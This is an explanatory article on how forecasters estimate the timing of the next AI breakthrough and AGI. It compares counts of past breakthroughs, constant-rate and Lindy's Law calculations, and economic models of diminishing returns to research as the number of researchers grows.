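# Does a larger AI research effort bring the next breakthrough sooner? How forecasters disagree

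## What is a breakthrough-driven forecast, and why does the number of researchers matter to it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. An AGI timeline is a prediction of when it will arrive. The most useful timelines give probabilities by date, because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave such a timeline in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025). The AI company Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system that matches Nobel laureates in most disciplines, by early 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of that at about 6 percent, but thought such systems more likely than not within ten years.

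A breakthrough is a new idea that changes what AI systems can do, as distinct from more computing power or steady refinement. The transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind today's language models, is the usual example. A breakthrough-driven forecast estimates when AGI will arrive based on how many breakthroughs it still requires and how often they come. Forecasters who reason this way disagree about whether rapid growth in the number of AI researchers should bring the next breakthrough sooner.

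### What the forecasters mean by AGI

Forecasters disagree about dates partly because they define AGI differently. Steve Newman, who writes about AI on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, counts a system as AGI only if it can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95 percent of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet (*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, 2025). *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses a less demanding standard, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.

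By looser standards, AGI is already here. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered no definition, and that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in his own definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Anyone who agrees with Huang has nothing left to forecast, so the debate about missing breakthroughs concerns the stricter definitions.

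### Trends and missing ideas

The main alternative to counting breakthroughs is to extend a trend. Greenblatt's forecast relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled human, then finds the task length at which AI systems succeed half the time. That length has grown exponentially for years. In November 2025, Greenblatt extended the curve and projected that it would reach about 16 hours by the end of 2026, which was too slow to meet Anthropic's date.

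Other trend forecasts start from compute, the computing power that companies use to train AI systems and run experiments on them. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". A forecaster who believed AGI needed a thousand times today's effective compute would therefore expect it in three years if the trend held.

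That sum includes new ideas only as part of the steady gain from algorithms, not as particular discoveries. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of that gain to many small changes rather than to a few advances like the transformer. *The case for AGI by 2030* similarly argues that much of AI progress is closer to engineering than to the huge intellectual breakthroughs people imagine it requires.

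One reason to think AI still lacks a key idea is that a model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so it does not go on learning from its work as a person does. In an April 2026 interview, summarised in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. Genewein and colleagues describe a relatively broad consensus that present methods will not reach human-level AGI unless researchers add such capabilities.

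A rising score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems, does not show whether the gap is closing. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills, Astra scored 99.9 percent with special supporting software and 62.7 percent with the standard setup. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisers called the model a step change in efficient learning but warned that success in closed puzzles does not prove general intelligence. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six missing abilities, including generalization and data efficiency, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. The ARC-AGI-3 results make that claim hard to defend, but they don't show how much progress is still needed.

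In Greenblatt's forecast, a breakthrough large enough to change the trend would make AGI arrive earlier, but he gives this possibility little weight because he thinks such breakthroughs happen closer to once a decade than once every couple of years. Newman instead thinks AGI can't arrive without several breakthroughs.

Much also depends on what a forecaster counts as a breakthrough, so two people can agree on what AI lacks and still disagree on whether it will take a breakthrough to supply it. Newman expects that one of the necessary breakthroughs will probably be a way for AI systems to learn continuously. Genewein and colleagues class the same problem among the "evolutions" of current methods, because a large research community is already working on it with frontier-scale models. They reserve the term "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture, which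 they consider nearly impossible to predict.

A forecaster can also think that AGI requires a missing idea and still expect it soon. In December 2025, Hassabis said AGI could be five to ten years away. In October 2026, he expected it in 2028 or 2029, though he still had his list of unsolved problems. Scott Alexander argues more generally in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even if AGI requires an advance as large as the invention of language models, the record of past advances suggests a fair chance of the next one within a few years.

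### From a count of breakthroughs to a date

Arguments like Alexander's rely on a base rate (how often something has happened in the past) as a first estimate of how often it will happen in future. The simplest breakthrough-driven forecast multiplies the number of breakthroughs still to come by the average time between them.

Newman used this method in a January 2025 forecast. In the about 22 months between the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the expected release of its o3 model, he saw one major breakthrough, the use of trial and reward to train models on chains of reasoning they had generated themselves. He thought AGI needed several more breakthroughs and should therefore take at least twice as long again, so he had a hard time imagining it before the end of 2028 without unusual luck. That date is still two years off, and continual learning, which he singled out, was still on Hassabis's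 list in the spring of 2026.

Newman saw that the past interval between breakthroughs might not hold. Bigger budgets and help from AI could speed up the work. Harder problems could slow it down, and so could running out of easily obtained resources, such as ready-made training data and engineers to hire from other fields. He didn't estimate the size of either effect. To do so, a forecaster needs to measure research effort, the total work that goes into AI research. The usual unit is the researcher-year, one researcher working for one year.

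A small invented example shows how much hangs on the choice of unit. Suppose that the last breakthrough took ten years and 100,000 researcher-years, which means that about 10,000 people were at work on average. Suppose also that 20,000 people work on the problem today, and that their number stays there. The expected wait is then

wait = researcher-years required ÷ researchers at work.

A forecaster who counts calendar years expects the next breakthrough in about ten years, because the last one took ten. A second forecaster, who counts researcher-years, divides the 100,000 researcher-years the last breakthrough took by the current 20,000 researchers and expects the next one in five years. A third also counts researcher-years but thinks the next idea is twice as hard to find, and so divides 200,000 by 20,000 and expects it in ten years. All three accept the same history. The first and third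 even agree on the date, but if the field doubled again, the first would still say ten years while the third would say five.

These waits are averages. If breakthroughs arrive at random around a steady average rate, an average wait of ten years gives a 26 percent chance of the next one within three years, while an average wait of five years gives a 45 percent chance. The choice of unit therefore makes a large difference to a company or government making plans. Formal models have to make the same choice. Tom Davidson's 2021 model for Open Philanthropy, for instance, can use time, the number of researchers or compute.

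Headcount may also be a poor measure of the effort going into the search. Two teams may do the same experiment, new recruits may be less skilled than existing researchers, and many AI researchers work on problems unrelated to the missing idea. Effective research effort is the headcount adjusted for all three. The last adjustment could be large. Alexander expects the leading AI companies to avoid the risk of a new paradigm for as long as larger versions of current systems keep improving. If he is right, much of their staff adds little to the search today. He also expects them to turn to the alternatives quickly if that improvement stops, so effective effort could jump without any new hiring.

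### Four positions on the number of researchers

Some forecasters think that a field's growing number of researchers only offsets the growing difficulty of its problems, so the wait between breakthroughs stays about the same. Alexander regards this as the normal pattern. In the example, the forecaster with this view doubles both the workforce and the difficulty and estimates a ten-year wait.

However, Alexander does not expect AI to follow the pattern. He argues that the number of AI researchers has grown at a pace unprecedented in science and will grow even faster once AI systems contribute to the research, so the next breakthrough should come sooner than past intervals suggest. In the example, if the workforce quadruples and the difficulty doubles, the breakthrough takes 200,000 researcher-years divided by 40,000 researchers, or five years.

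A forecaster can also accept that extra researchers shorten the wait but expect them to contribute much less than the headcount suggests. If each of the 10,000 newcomers in the example adds only half as much as a researcher from the earlier period, the effective workforce is 15,000, and the wait for an idea no harder than the last is six years and eight months instead of five. Greenblatt has made a similar estimate about researchers' speed rather than their number. He thinks that AI tools that made engineers effectively ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70 percent.

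The remaining position is that headcount hardly matters, because something else is scarce. One commenter on Newman's post argued that progress depends on large experiments, and that the shortage is of compute and of senior researchers who can judge which experiments to run. The commenter reasoned that if companies were short of ordinary engineers, they would already have hired them. François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize, said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, which *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models. If Chollet is right, the shortage is of people working on other approaches, and another 10,000 researchers who all worked on language models would do little to bring the next breakthrough sooner.

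## How often have breakthroughs come, and what wait does that imply?

Forecasters who predict the next breakthrough from past ones count anywhere from more than one a year to about one in forty years, mainly because they differ on how big an advance must be to qualify. Some then estimate the wait by assuming that breakthroughs arrive at a steady average rate. Others use Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that if something has lasted a given time, it has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again.

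### The competing counts

In his May 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists six landmarks on the road to today's language models:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with layers of artificial neurons between input and output
- 2010: modern deep learning, which trains networks with many such layers
- 2017: the transformer, and with it the large language model
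- 2022: training on human feedback, and chatbots
- 2024: chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model spends extra computing time working through a problem before it answers

Alexander treats the list as a family tree. Today's chatbots all share a recent ancestor, but they share only a very distant one with some other descendants of the 1967 perceptron. For anyone who thinks language models are a dead end, the size of the missing idea depends on how far back the branch that leads to AGI splits off. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and well-known critic of language models, thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but not language models. That puts the split after 2010 and calls for a new idea about as large as the transformer. Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine insights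 from deep learning with something else, which puts the split further back and makes the missing idea larger.

Ryan Greenblatt sets a higher bar for a breakthrough than Alexander does. His figure of roughly one a decade counts only breakthroughs that lift progress in automating software engineering above its existing trend. In his post for Redwood Research, he argues that the trend already includes some substantial advances. If the earliest METR measurements can be trusted, they go back to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so Alexander's last two landmarks both fall within the period of the trend. A forecaster using Greenblatt's bar might therefore count no breakthroughs in the years when Alexander counts two.

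Greenblatt adds in a footnote that trend-breaking jumps should become rarer as the field grows, because of the law of large numbers. The sum of many independent things varies less, in proportion to its size, than the sum of a few. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of 100 independent contributions, each varying by about as much as its average size. The total would then vary by about 10 percent from year to year. With 10,000 contributions, it would vary by about 1 percent. Progress in the larger field may be much faster, but it is also smoother, so fewer years break the trend.

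The argument fails if a few contributions are far larger than the rest, because the total then still jumps whenever one of them arrives. Greenblatt acknowledges this complication, which matters a good deal here because people who think AGI requires a missing idea usually picture research this way, with most papers adding little and a rare one changing the field.

The Median Group, a small research organisation, counted much smaller steps. In 2018 it compiled a timeline of the insights behind current AI, which stretches back to China's Han Dynasty according to *More Insight Timelines*, and built a forecasting model on them. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, described the model around the end of 2022 in a review of AI timelines. The modellers counted discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM ("long short-term memory"), a 1997 neural network design that can carry information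 across long sequences. They fitted a straight line to the count since 1945 and assumed that insights would keep arriving at the same pace. The user supplies a guess about what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, either as a specific set of probabilities or as a standard heavy-tailed curve.

In Epoch AI's summary, the model gives a 4 percent chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 15 percent by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000. The median is so late almost entirely because of the guess about what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. If they have found half in about 75 years at a steady pace, the other half will take another 75. If they have found a tenth, the rest will take 675. A median after 3000 means almost a thousand more years at the post-war pace, which implies that roughly nine-tenths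 of the insights, or more, are still missing. The historical count does not support that belief, because it can show how fast researchers found insights but not how many are left.

Epoch AI's staff gave the model a weight of 3 percent among the five formal models they reviewed, compared with 50 percent for one based mainly on compute. They also doubted the straight line, which is too optimistic if researchers have been making the easiest discoveries first and too pessimistic if more investment in research speeds up discovery. The 4 percent for 2030 is now far from Demis Hassabis's forecast.

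Breakthroughs are frequent if the bar is low enough. BenchCouncil's *AI100* lists the top 100 AI achievements from 1943 to 2021, which is more than one a year. AI Impacts tried to make a stricter bar measurable in *Discontinuous progress in history*, which covers technology in general. It counted an event as a "discontinuity" if some measure of progress jumped at least ten years ahead of its previous trend, and called the discontinuity "robust" if it was clearly outside any plausible extrapolation. Forty-eight other events produced jumps of ten years or more, but in trends so unclear that the jump might not mean much. A forecaster who used this definition for AI would still have to make many judgments about what the trend was.

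### What a constant rate implies

If the rate is constant and breakthroughs come once every m years on average, the chance of one in any single day is tiny and is the same every day. Multiplying together the chances of no breakthrough on each day for t years gives a chance of exp(−t ÷ m) that none arrives in that time. Therefore

chance of at least one breakthrough in t years = 1 − exp(−t ÷ m).

The table applies this formula to the different counts, as an illustration. Each average interval except Greenblatt's is the length of a period divided by the number of events in it.

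| Count | Average interval | Chance of at least one in 3 years | Chance of at least one in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchCouncil's 100 achievements, 1943–2021 | 0.8 years | 98% | over 99% |
| Alexander's four landmarks since 2010 | 4 years | 53% | 92% |
| The same period without the 2010 landmark | 5.3 years | 43% | 85% |
| Greenblatt's trend-breaking advances | 10 years | 26% | 63% |
| Alexander's six landmarks since 1950 | 13 years | 21% | 54% |
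| The gap before deep learning, 1967–2010 | 43 years | 7% | 21% |

Four of the six rows come from Alexander's list of landmarks. The implied chance of a breakthrough in the next ten years ranges from 21 percent to 92 percent, depending on which part of the list a forecaster uses.

The four-year and 5.3-year rows differ because of a common counting error. Someone who starts counting in 2010 because deep learning arrived then has picked a period certain to contain at least one breakthrough. Counting that breakthrough, but not the long wait before it, makes the rate look too high. It is fairer to count only the three landmarks in the 16 years that followed, which gives one every 5.3 years.

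Three events are also too few to estimate the average interval precisely. By the usual 95 percent standard, three in 16 years is consistent with a true average anywhere from two to 25 years. The chance of at least one breakthrough in the next ten years is 99 percent if the average is two years and 33 percent if it is 25. The percentages in the table are therefore less exact than they look, even if the list of breakthroughs is right.

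Greenblatt's rate of one breakthrough per decade is reasonably consistent with his 6 percent estimate for "powerful AI" by Anthropic's date of early 2027, which he took to mean the first third of the year. He thought meeting that date would probably require a breakthrough that made progress much faster than the trend. At his rate, the chance of at least one breakthrough in the 18 months after his post was about 14 percent. The chance of meeting the date this way was lower, because the breakthrough would also have had to come early in that period and be large enough to close the whole gap between the trend and powerful AI.

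All of these figures are for one breakthrough, and some forecasters, such as Steve Newman, think AGI needs more. If it needs three and they come once a decade, the chance of getting all three within ten years is 8 percent, compared with 63 percent for one. If one comes every four years, the chance of all three is 46 percent. A forecaster who counts smaller advances as breakthroughs has to assume that AGI needs more of them. If one forecaster thinks AGI needs a single huge idea of a kind that comes every 40 years, and another thinks it needs ten smaller ideas of a kind that comes every four years, both expect to wait 40 years on average. But the first should put the chance of success within ten years at 22 percent, and the second at about 1 in 3,600, because one idea is much more likely than ten to arrive that far ahead of the average.

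A constant rate doesn't fit Alexander's full list very well. If six landmarks fell at random over the 76 years from 1950 to 2026, the chance that four or more landed in the last 16 would be only about 2 percent. Leaving out the 2010 landmark, which sets the start of that period, raises the chance to about 7 percent. So either the pace really has increased, or Alexander sets a lower bar for recent landmarks than for old ones.

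### Lindy's Law

Alexander expects the wait for the next breakthrough of the relevant size to be about as long as the time since the last one. He doesn't use an average rate.

The rule follows from an assumption about timing. Suppose that the gap between two breakthroughs lasts T years in all, and that a forecaster looks at it at a random moment, when a years have passed. The share of the gap that has passed, a ÷ T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait will last more than t further years only if T is greater than a + t, which is the same as saying that the share is below a ÷ (a + t). The chance that a number picked evenly between 0 and 1 falls below some value is that value itself, so

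chance of waiting more than t further years = a ÷ (a + t).

This chance is one half when t equals a, so the median wait is the time that has already passed. It is three-quarters when t is a third of a, so there is a 25 percent chance that the wait is at most a third of the time that has already passed.

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so Alexander estimates a median wait of nine years for the next idea of that size, with a 25 percent chance that it arrives within three. Deep learning was 16 years old, so for an idea that large he estimates a median wait of 16 years, with a 25 percent chance that it arrives within about five. He points out that people who think language models are enough to reach AGI expect it about that soon, in three to five years.

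The same formula works for Alexander's other landmarks, and the wait it gives depends heavily on how big the missing idea is. The first, second and last rows of this table are illustrations, not his forecasts.

| An idea at least as large as | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | 25% chance of waiting longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
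| Training on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The last column is as much a part of the forecast as the third. Lindy's Law gives a 25 percent chance that the next idea as large as the transformer comes within three years, and an equal chance that it takes more than 27. Alexander mentions only the chance of a short wait because he is answering people who think a missing paradigm makes AGI too distant to worry about, and his argument works against them. A company or government planning for both possibilities would also need the chance of a long wait.

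In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander explains why the rule should be trusted. He imagines a traveller who knows nothing about geysers and finds one with a sign saying it last erupted 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence, because the traveller would have arrived at the very end of an immense cycle. If the sign said ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour would seem quite likely, and the formula gives a probability of 86 percent.

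In that essay he applies the rule to the rapid improvement of AI, which he dates from 2019. The trend has lasted seven years, so he puts the chance that it ends within the next two at 22 percent, which is 2 ÷ (7 + 2). He also says that a process will continue "on average" for about as long as it already has. This is true of the median but not of the average, which is infinite because the formula gives so much weight to very long durations.

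A constant rate and Lindy's formula give different forecasts even when both have a median wait of nine years. With a constant rate, there is a 25 percent chance of a breakthrough within 3.7 years, a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 18 years, and a 10 percent chance of waiting more than 30. With Lindy's formula, the corresponding figures are three, 27 and 81 years. Epoch AI noted a similar contrast in a model of how often the world economy has shifted to a much more productive way of working. The model's waits were much longer with a heavy-tailed distribution, the family to which Lindy's formula belongs, than with a constant rate.

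Under Lindy's Law, every year without a breakthrough makes the expected wait longer, whereas with a known constant rate, the chance of one in the tenth year is the same as in the first, even after nine years without one. The difference comes from whether the forecaster claims to know the rate. A forecaster who thinks breakthroughs come at a steady but unknown rate can estimate it from the record. If n breakthroughs have come in A years, a standard method gives a chance of (A ÷ (A + t))ⁿ that none arrives in the next t years, which is Lindy's formula when n is 1.

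So Lindy's Law in effect estimates a rate from a single event. With the three landmarks after 2010, the same method gives a 77 percent chance of another within ten years. This is lower than the 85 percent in the first table because the method allows for uncertainty about the rate. With all six landmarks since 1950, it gives 52 percent instead of 54. Tom Davidson's model uses a similar method, known as Laplace's rule.

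### When the rule holds, and whether it is an upper bound

Alexander recommends Lindy's Law for "conditions of true ignorance" and says that it is better to understand the process when one can. But his own list gives him some information. He knows of a 43-year gap between two landmarks, and he thinks he knows roughly how large each one was. A full record of past breakthroughs would be a better guide than Lindy's Law.

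The other condition is that the forecaster looks at a random moment. On Alexander's list, the next landmark after the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 came in 2010. In 1977, the rule would have given a median date of 1987 for that landmark and a 25 percent chance that it came after 2007. In 2000, the rule would have given a median of 2033, which was 23 years too late. These errors would balance out if people asked the question equally often throughout a gap, but they probably ask it more often near the start, because interest in AI is greatest soon after something impressive has happened. Forecasts made early in a gap tend to be too short. This is less of a problem for Alexander's nine-year and 16-year figures than it would be for a figure that started from 2024.

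Alexander calls Lindy's Law a "useful upper bound" on the wait because he thinks the rapid growth in the number of AI researchers makes the true odds better than the formula suggests. The wait can still exceed the median, and by the formula it does so half the time. Without the argument about researcher growth, the rule gives something more like a middle estimate. If ideas as large as deep learning come once in 43 years, as the gap before 2010 suggests, the median wait for the next is about 30 years, compared with 16 under Lindy's Law. The chance of one in the next ten years is then 21 percent, compared with 38 percent under Lindy's Law. But if ideas as large as the transformer come every 5.3 years, the median wait for the next is less than four years, compared with nine under Lindy's Law.

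A wait can also continue because nobody is willing to fund the work that would end it. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how three or four generations of technology raised the airspeed record in turn, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The series stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop the next technology. Someone who had projected another generation from the earlier ones would have waited in vain. The comparison is weak as a prediction about AI, because AI companies have much stronger reasons to continue. But it does show that neither a constant rate nor Lindy's Law puts an upper bound on the wait by itself, since both assume that people keep searching.

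These waits end when the idea appears, and AGI might take longer. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander attributes most of that delay to the work of building ever larger systems, and he expects companies to scale up a new paradigm quickly because they now have the computing power. Greenblatt is more cautious, because he thinks a large breakthrough would quite likely depend on a new type of training that requires new types of data, and that people usually need time to work out how to use a new method well. He therefore expects its effects to be spread over some period. Each view has some support, since companies have far more compute than in 2017 but would still have to collect the data for a new type of training.

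### How the count can mislead

Alexander's list consists of breakthroughs that led to the systems that succeeded, so people working at the time couldn't have written it. One commenter on his Astral Codex Ten essay dropped out of an AI doctorate in 2016, thinking deep learning was a fad. By Alexander's dates, modern deep learning was then six years old and the transformer was a year away.

Experts have the same difficulty. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, gave a lot of space to recent mathematical theories of an ideal, universal AI and asked whether people would one day consider them a milestone. Twenty years later, Alexander's list has no entry for those theories, or for anything else between 1967 and 2010.

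The 43-year gap contains at least one breakthrough by the Median Group's bar, the LSTM, which dates from 1997. BenchCouncil lists others, including Isomap in 2000 and t-SNE in 2008, both methods for reducing complicated data to a few dimensions. Deep learning also drew on ideas from the 1970s and 1980s that became powerful only when researchers had enough data and computing power. Dating those ideas from when people first had them would shrink the gap, and 2010 would look more like the year when old breakthroughs began to produce results than the year of a new one.

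Hindsight can bias the forecast in both directions. It makes past progress look slower when later writers forget advances that seemed important at the time. It can also miss a recent breakthrough. The general public recognized the transformer's importance only with ChatGPT, five years after its invention. If recognition takes that long again, someone may have published the next idea of that size at any time since about 2021, so the wait for it may already be over.

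The way people remember recent events adds a further distortion. Schmidhuber observed that each major breakthrough in computing seemed to take about half as long to arrive as the one before. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, and Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer about two centuries later. The theory of computation and the first working programmable machines followed a century after that, in the 1930s and early 1940s, and the World Wide Web followed half a century later, in 1990. On this pattern, the next radical change was due 25 years later, in 2015. Since 25 years, 12.5 years, 6.25 years and so on add up to 50, the series would converge around 2040.

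Schmidhuber's prediction for 2015 is hard to judge. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, and a lenient reader could count either as the predicted change. The next change in the series would be due in mid-2027, and there will probably be enough advances around then for a lenient reader to find one that fits.

Schmidhuber distrusted the pattern himself. He pointed out that he was born in 1963 and so had a personal interest in a date no later than 2040. He also imagined a historian in 1525 looking back at the printing press (around 1444), the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation about 24 years after that. Because the second gap was half the first, the historian might have predicted that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber suggested that individuals and societies may give equal space in memory to the last two years, the two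 before them, the four before those, the eight before those, and so on. Anyone who listed one great event for each period would then see acceleration, even if great events had always come at the same rate.

Alexander's list fits this description closely. In 2026 his four most recent landmarks were two, four, nine and 16 years old. If the ages kept doubling, the two landmarks before those would be about 32 and 64 years old, close to the ages of the LSTM and the 1967 perceptron. These dates are too few to prove that memory produced the pattern, and a real acceleration could also have produced it. But Schmidhuber's explanation does predict it, which weakens the list as evidence that breakthroughs have become more frequent.

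A falling bar for what counts as a breakthrough has a similar effect, and it can mislead a forecaster even when the list has no errors. Suppose the first discovery in a field takes ten years, the next four take eight, six, five and four years, and each is half as large as the one before. A chart of discoveries would show acceleration, but progress per year would have fallen by more than 80 percent, from one unit in ten years to a sixteenth of a unit in four.

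A forecaster who had decided in advance to count only discoveries of at least a sixteenth of a unit would see the acceleration continue through the fifth discovery. The sixth would be too small to count, so breakthroughs would suddenly appear to stop. A less careful forecaster would also count the sixth, at a thirty-second of a unit, and the acceleration would seem to continue. If each discovery were only a few percent smaller than the last, the change would be much harder to notice, and counting one more would seem reasonable each time.

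By Alexander's own account, the landmarks in his list aren't equally large. On his family tree, those of 2022 and 2024 separate close relatives, while that of 2010 separates distant ones. His forecast avoids this problem because he leaves out the last two when he calculates how long a new paradigm might take. Dividing the 16 years since 2010 by all four landmarks in that period would wrongly suggest that an idea as large as deep learning comes every four years.

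The newest items may still belong on the list. Newman also counted chain-of-thought reasoning as a major breakthrough, and much of what AI systems can do in 2026 depends on it. Dates alone can't show whether it was as large a breakthrough as the transformer. To judge that, a forecaster needs a measure that stays the same over time, such as the Median Group's comparison with the LSTM or AI Impacts' count of how many years of ordinary progress arrived at once. Greenblatt's approach partly meets this need, because he counts an advance only if it lifts progress above a measured trend. However, the METR trend is less than eight years old, and he puts the rate of such advances at about one in ten.

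## Why might many more researchers leave the wait unchanged?

A forecaster who expects a constant rate of breakthroughs from a field that keeps adding researchers is assuming that each breakthrough takes more work than the last. Economists call this diminishing returns to research. The best-known evidence for it comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which covers computer chips, crops, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

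### More researchers for the same progress

Their method relies on an equation from the theory of economic growth:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

Bloom and colleagues calculate research productivity from data by dividing the growth rate, which is the yearly percentage growth in some measure of technology, by the effective number of researchers. They estimate that number by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the going wage for skilled workers. A researcher who earns twice that wage therefore counts as two, which is how they account for differences in talent.

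Their clearest case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That pace, about 35 percent growth a year, held from 1971 to 2014, but the effective number of researchers needed to sustain it rose more than 18-fold. By this measure, each researcher in 2014 contributed about an eighteenth as much as one in 1971.

*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay that disputes the economists' conclusion, summarises their results for other fields. Yields of major US crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, while the research effort behind them rose sixfold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the US economy, research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed.

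### Jones's equation

Charles Jones, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed an equation in 1995 that predicts this pattern. He was responding to Paul Romer, whose 1990 model implied that a fixed number of researchers could sustain a fixed rate of economic growth for ever, and that twice as many would double it. Jones pointed out that research effort had risen enormously without any such acceleration. His equation, in its simplest form, is

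dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ.

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets how much each of them achieves. A^φ is the effect of existing knowledge on new research. If the exponent φ (phi) is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, as when engineers use good computers to design better ones. If φ is negative, earlier researchers have used up the easy discoveries, which economists call "fishing out". If φ is zero, existing knowledge has no effect.

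Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L × A^(φ−1). When φ is 1, A drops out and the growth rate depends only on the number of researchers, which is Romer's result. When φ is below 1, growth slows as technology advances, unless the number of researchers rises to compensate. To keep growth steady, that number has to grow at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of the technology.

Past discoveries can make later research easier even when φ is below 1. If φ is 0.5, a fixed team adds more transistors each year than the year before. But the total grows faster than the number added each year, so percentage growth still slows.

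The figures for chips and crops give a rough estimate of φ. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 6.7 percent a year, while transistor counts grew by 35 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second puts 1 − φ at about 0.19, so φ is about 0.8. The same calculation for crops gives a φ between about −2 and −4. Chip researchers therefore seem to have gained far more from earlier work than crop researchers did, though they still had diminishing returns. The comparison is loose, because doubling transistor counts and doubling crop yields are very different achievements.

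The equation also implies that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−φ) times as much research as the one before. That is the same amount if φ is 1, twice as much if φ is 0 and four times as much if φ is −1. For chips, each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the last.

### From harder problems to a constant wait

Jones's equation describes smooth progress, but similar reasoning applies to separate breakthroughs. Suppose each breakthrough takes k times as many researcher-years as the last, the number of researchers grows at a steady rate g, and the wait between breakthroughs has settled at T years.

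During each wait, the workforce grows by a factor of e^(gT). The field therefore does e^(gT) times as much research in each interval as it did in the one before. For the next breakthrough to arrive on schedule, that extra research has to match the extra difficulty, so

e^(gT) = k, which gives T = ln(k) ÷ g,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If each breakthrough takes twice the effort of the last and the workforce grows by 7 percent a year, the wait is 0.693 ÷ 0.07, or 9.9 years. The size of the field doesn't appear in the formula, so the answer is the same for a thousand researchers and for a million.

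The wait reaches this value even if it starts higher or lower. The table shows an invented field that starts with 10,000 researchers and grows by 7 percent a year. Its next breakthrough takes 100,000 researcher-years, and each later one takes twice as many as the one before.

| Breakthrough | Researcher-years needed | Researchers when it arrives | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 | 17,000 | 7.6 years |
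| Second | 200,000 | 31,000 | 8.6 years |
| Third | 400,000 | 59,000 | 9.2 years |
| Fourth | 800,000 | 115,000 | 9.5 years |
| Fifth | 1,600,000 | 227,000 | 9.7 years |

By the fifth breakthrough, the field has almost 23 times as many researchers as it started with, and the waits have become slightly longer, approaching 9.9 years. A sudden burst of hiring would bring the next few breakthroughs forward, but if growth then returned to 7 percent, the waits would gradually move back towards 9.9 years.

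In the formula, any steady growth rate combined with any steady rise in difficulty gives a constant wait, so the field doesn't have to grow at one particular pace to offset the difficulty of its problems. The particular numbers affect only the length of the wait. A forecaster who doesn't know k or g can therefore still have a good reason to count breakthroughs per calendar year, provided that neither has changed.

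Chips fit this description. If each doubling takes 14 percent more research than the last and research effort grows by 6.7 percent a year, the formula gives the two-year wait of Moore's Law. This shows how a field could multiply its research effort by 18 and still wait two years for each doubling. It doesn't test the formula, because both numbers come from the same record.

The arrangement can't last, because a field can't grow faster than the population forever. Acquisition Talk's *Is science slowing down?* quotes a 2018 post in which Scott Alexander made this point about science as a whole. Once as many people as possible are researchers, their number can grow only as fast as the population. If growth fell from 7 percent to 1 percent and difficulty kept doubling, the wait would lengthen from 9.9 years to 69.

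### Alexander's two claims about researcher numbers

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats a constant wait as normal for a growing field but expects the unusual growth of AI research to shorten it. Both claims follow from T = ln(k) ÷ g. If k and g are steady, the wait is constant. If g rises while k stays the same, the wait eventually shortens, and doubling the growth rate halves it.

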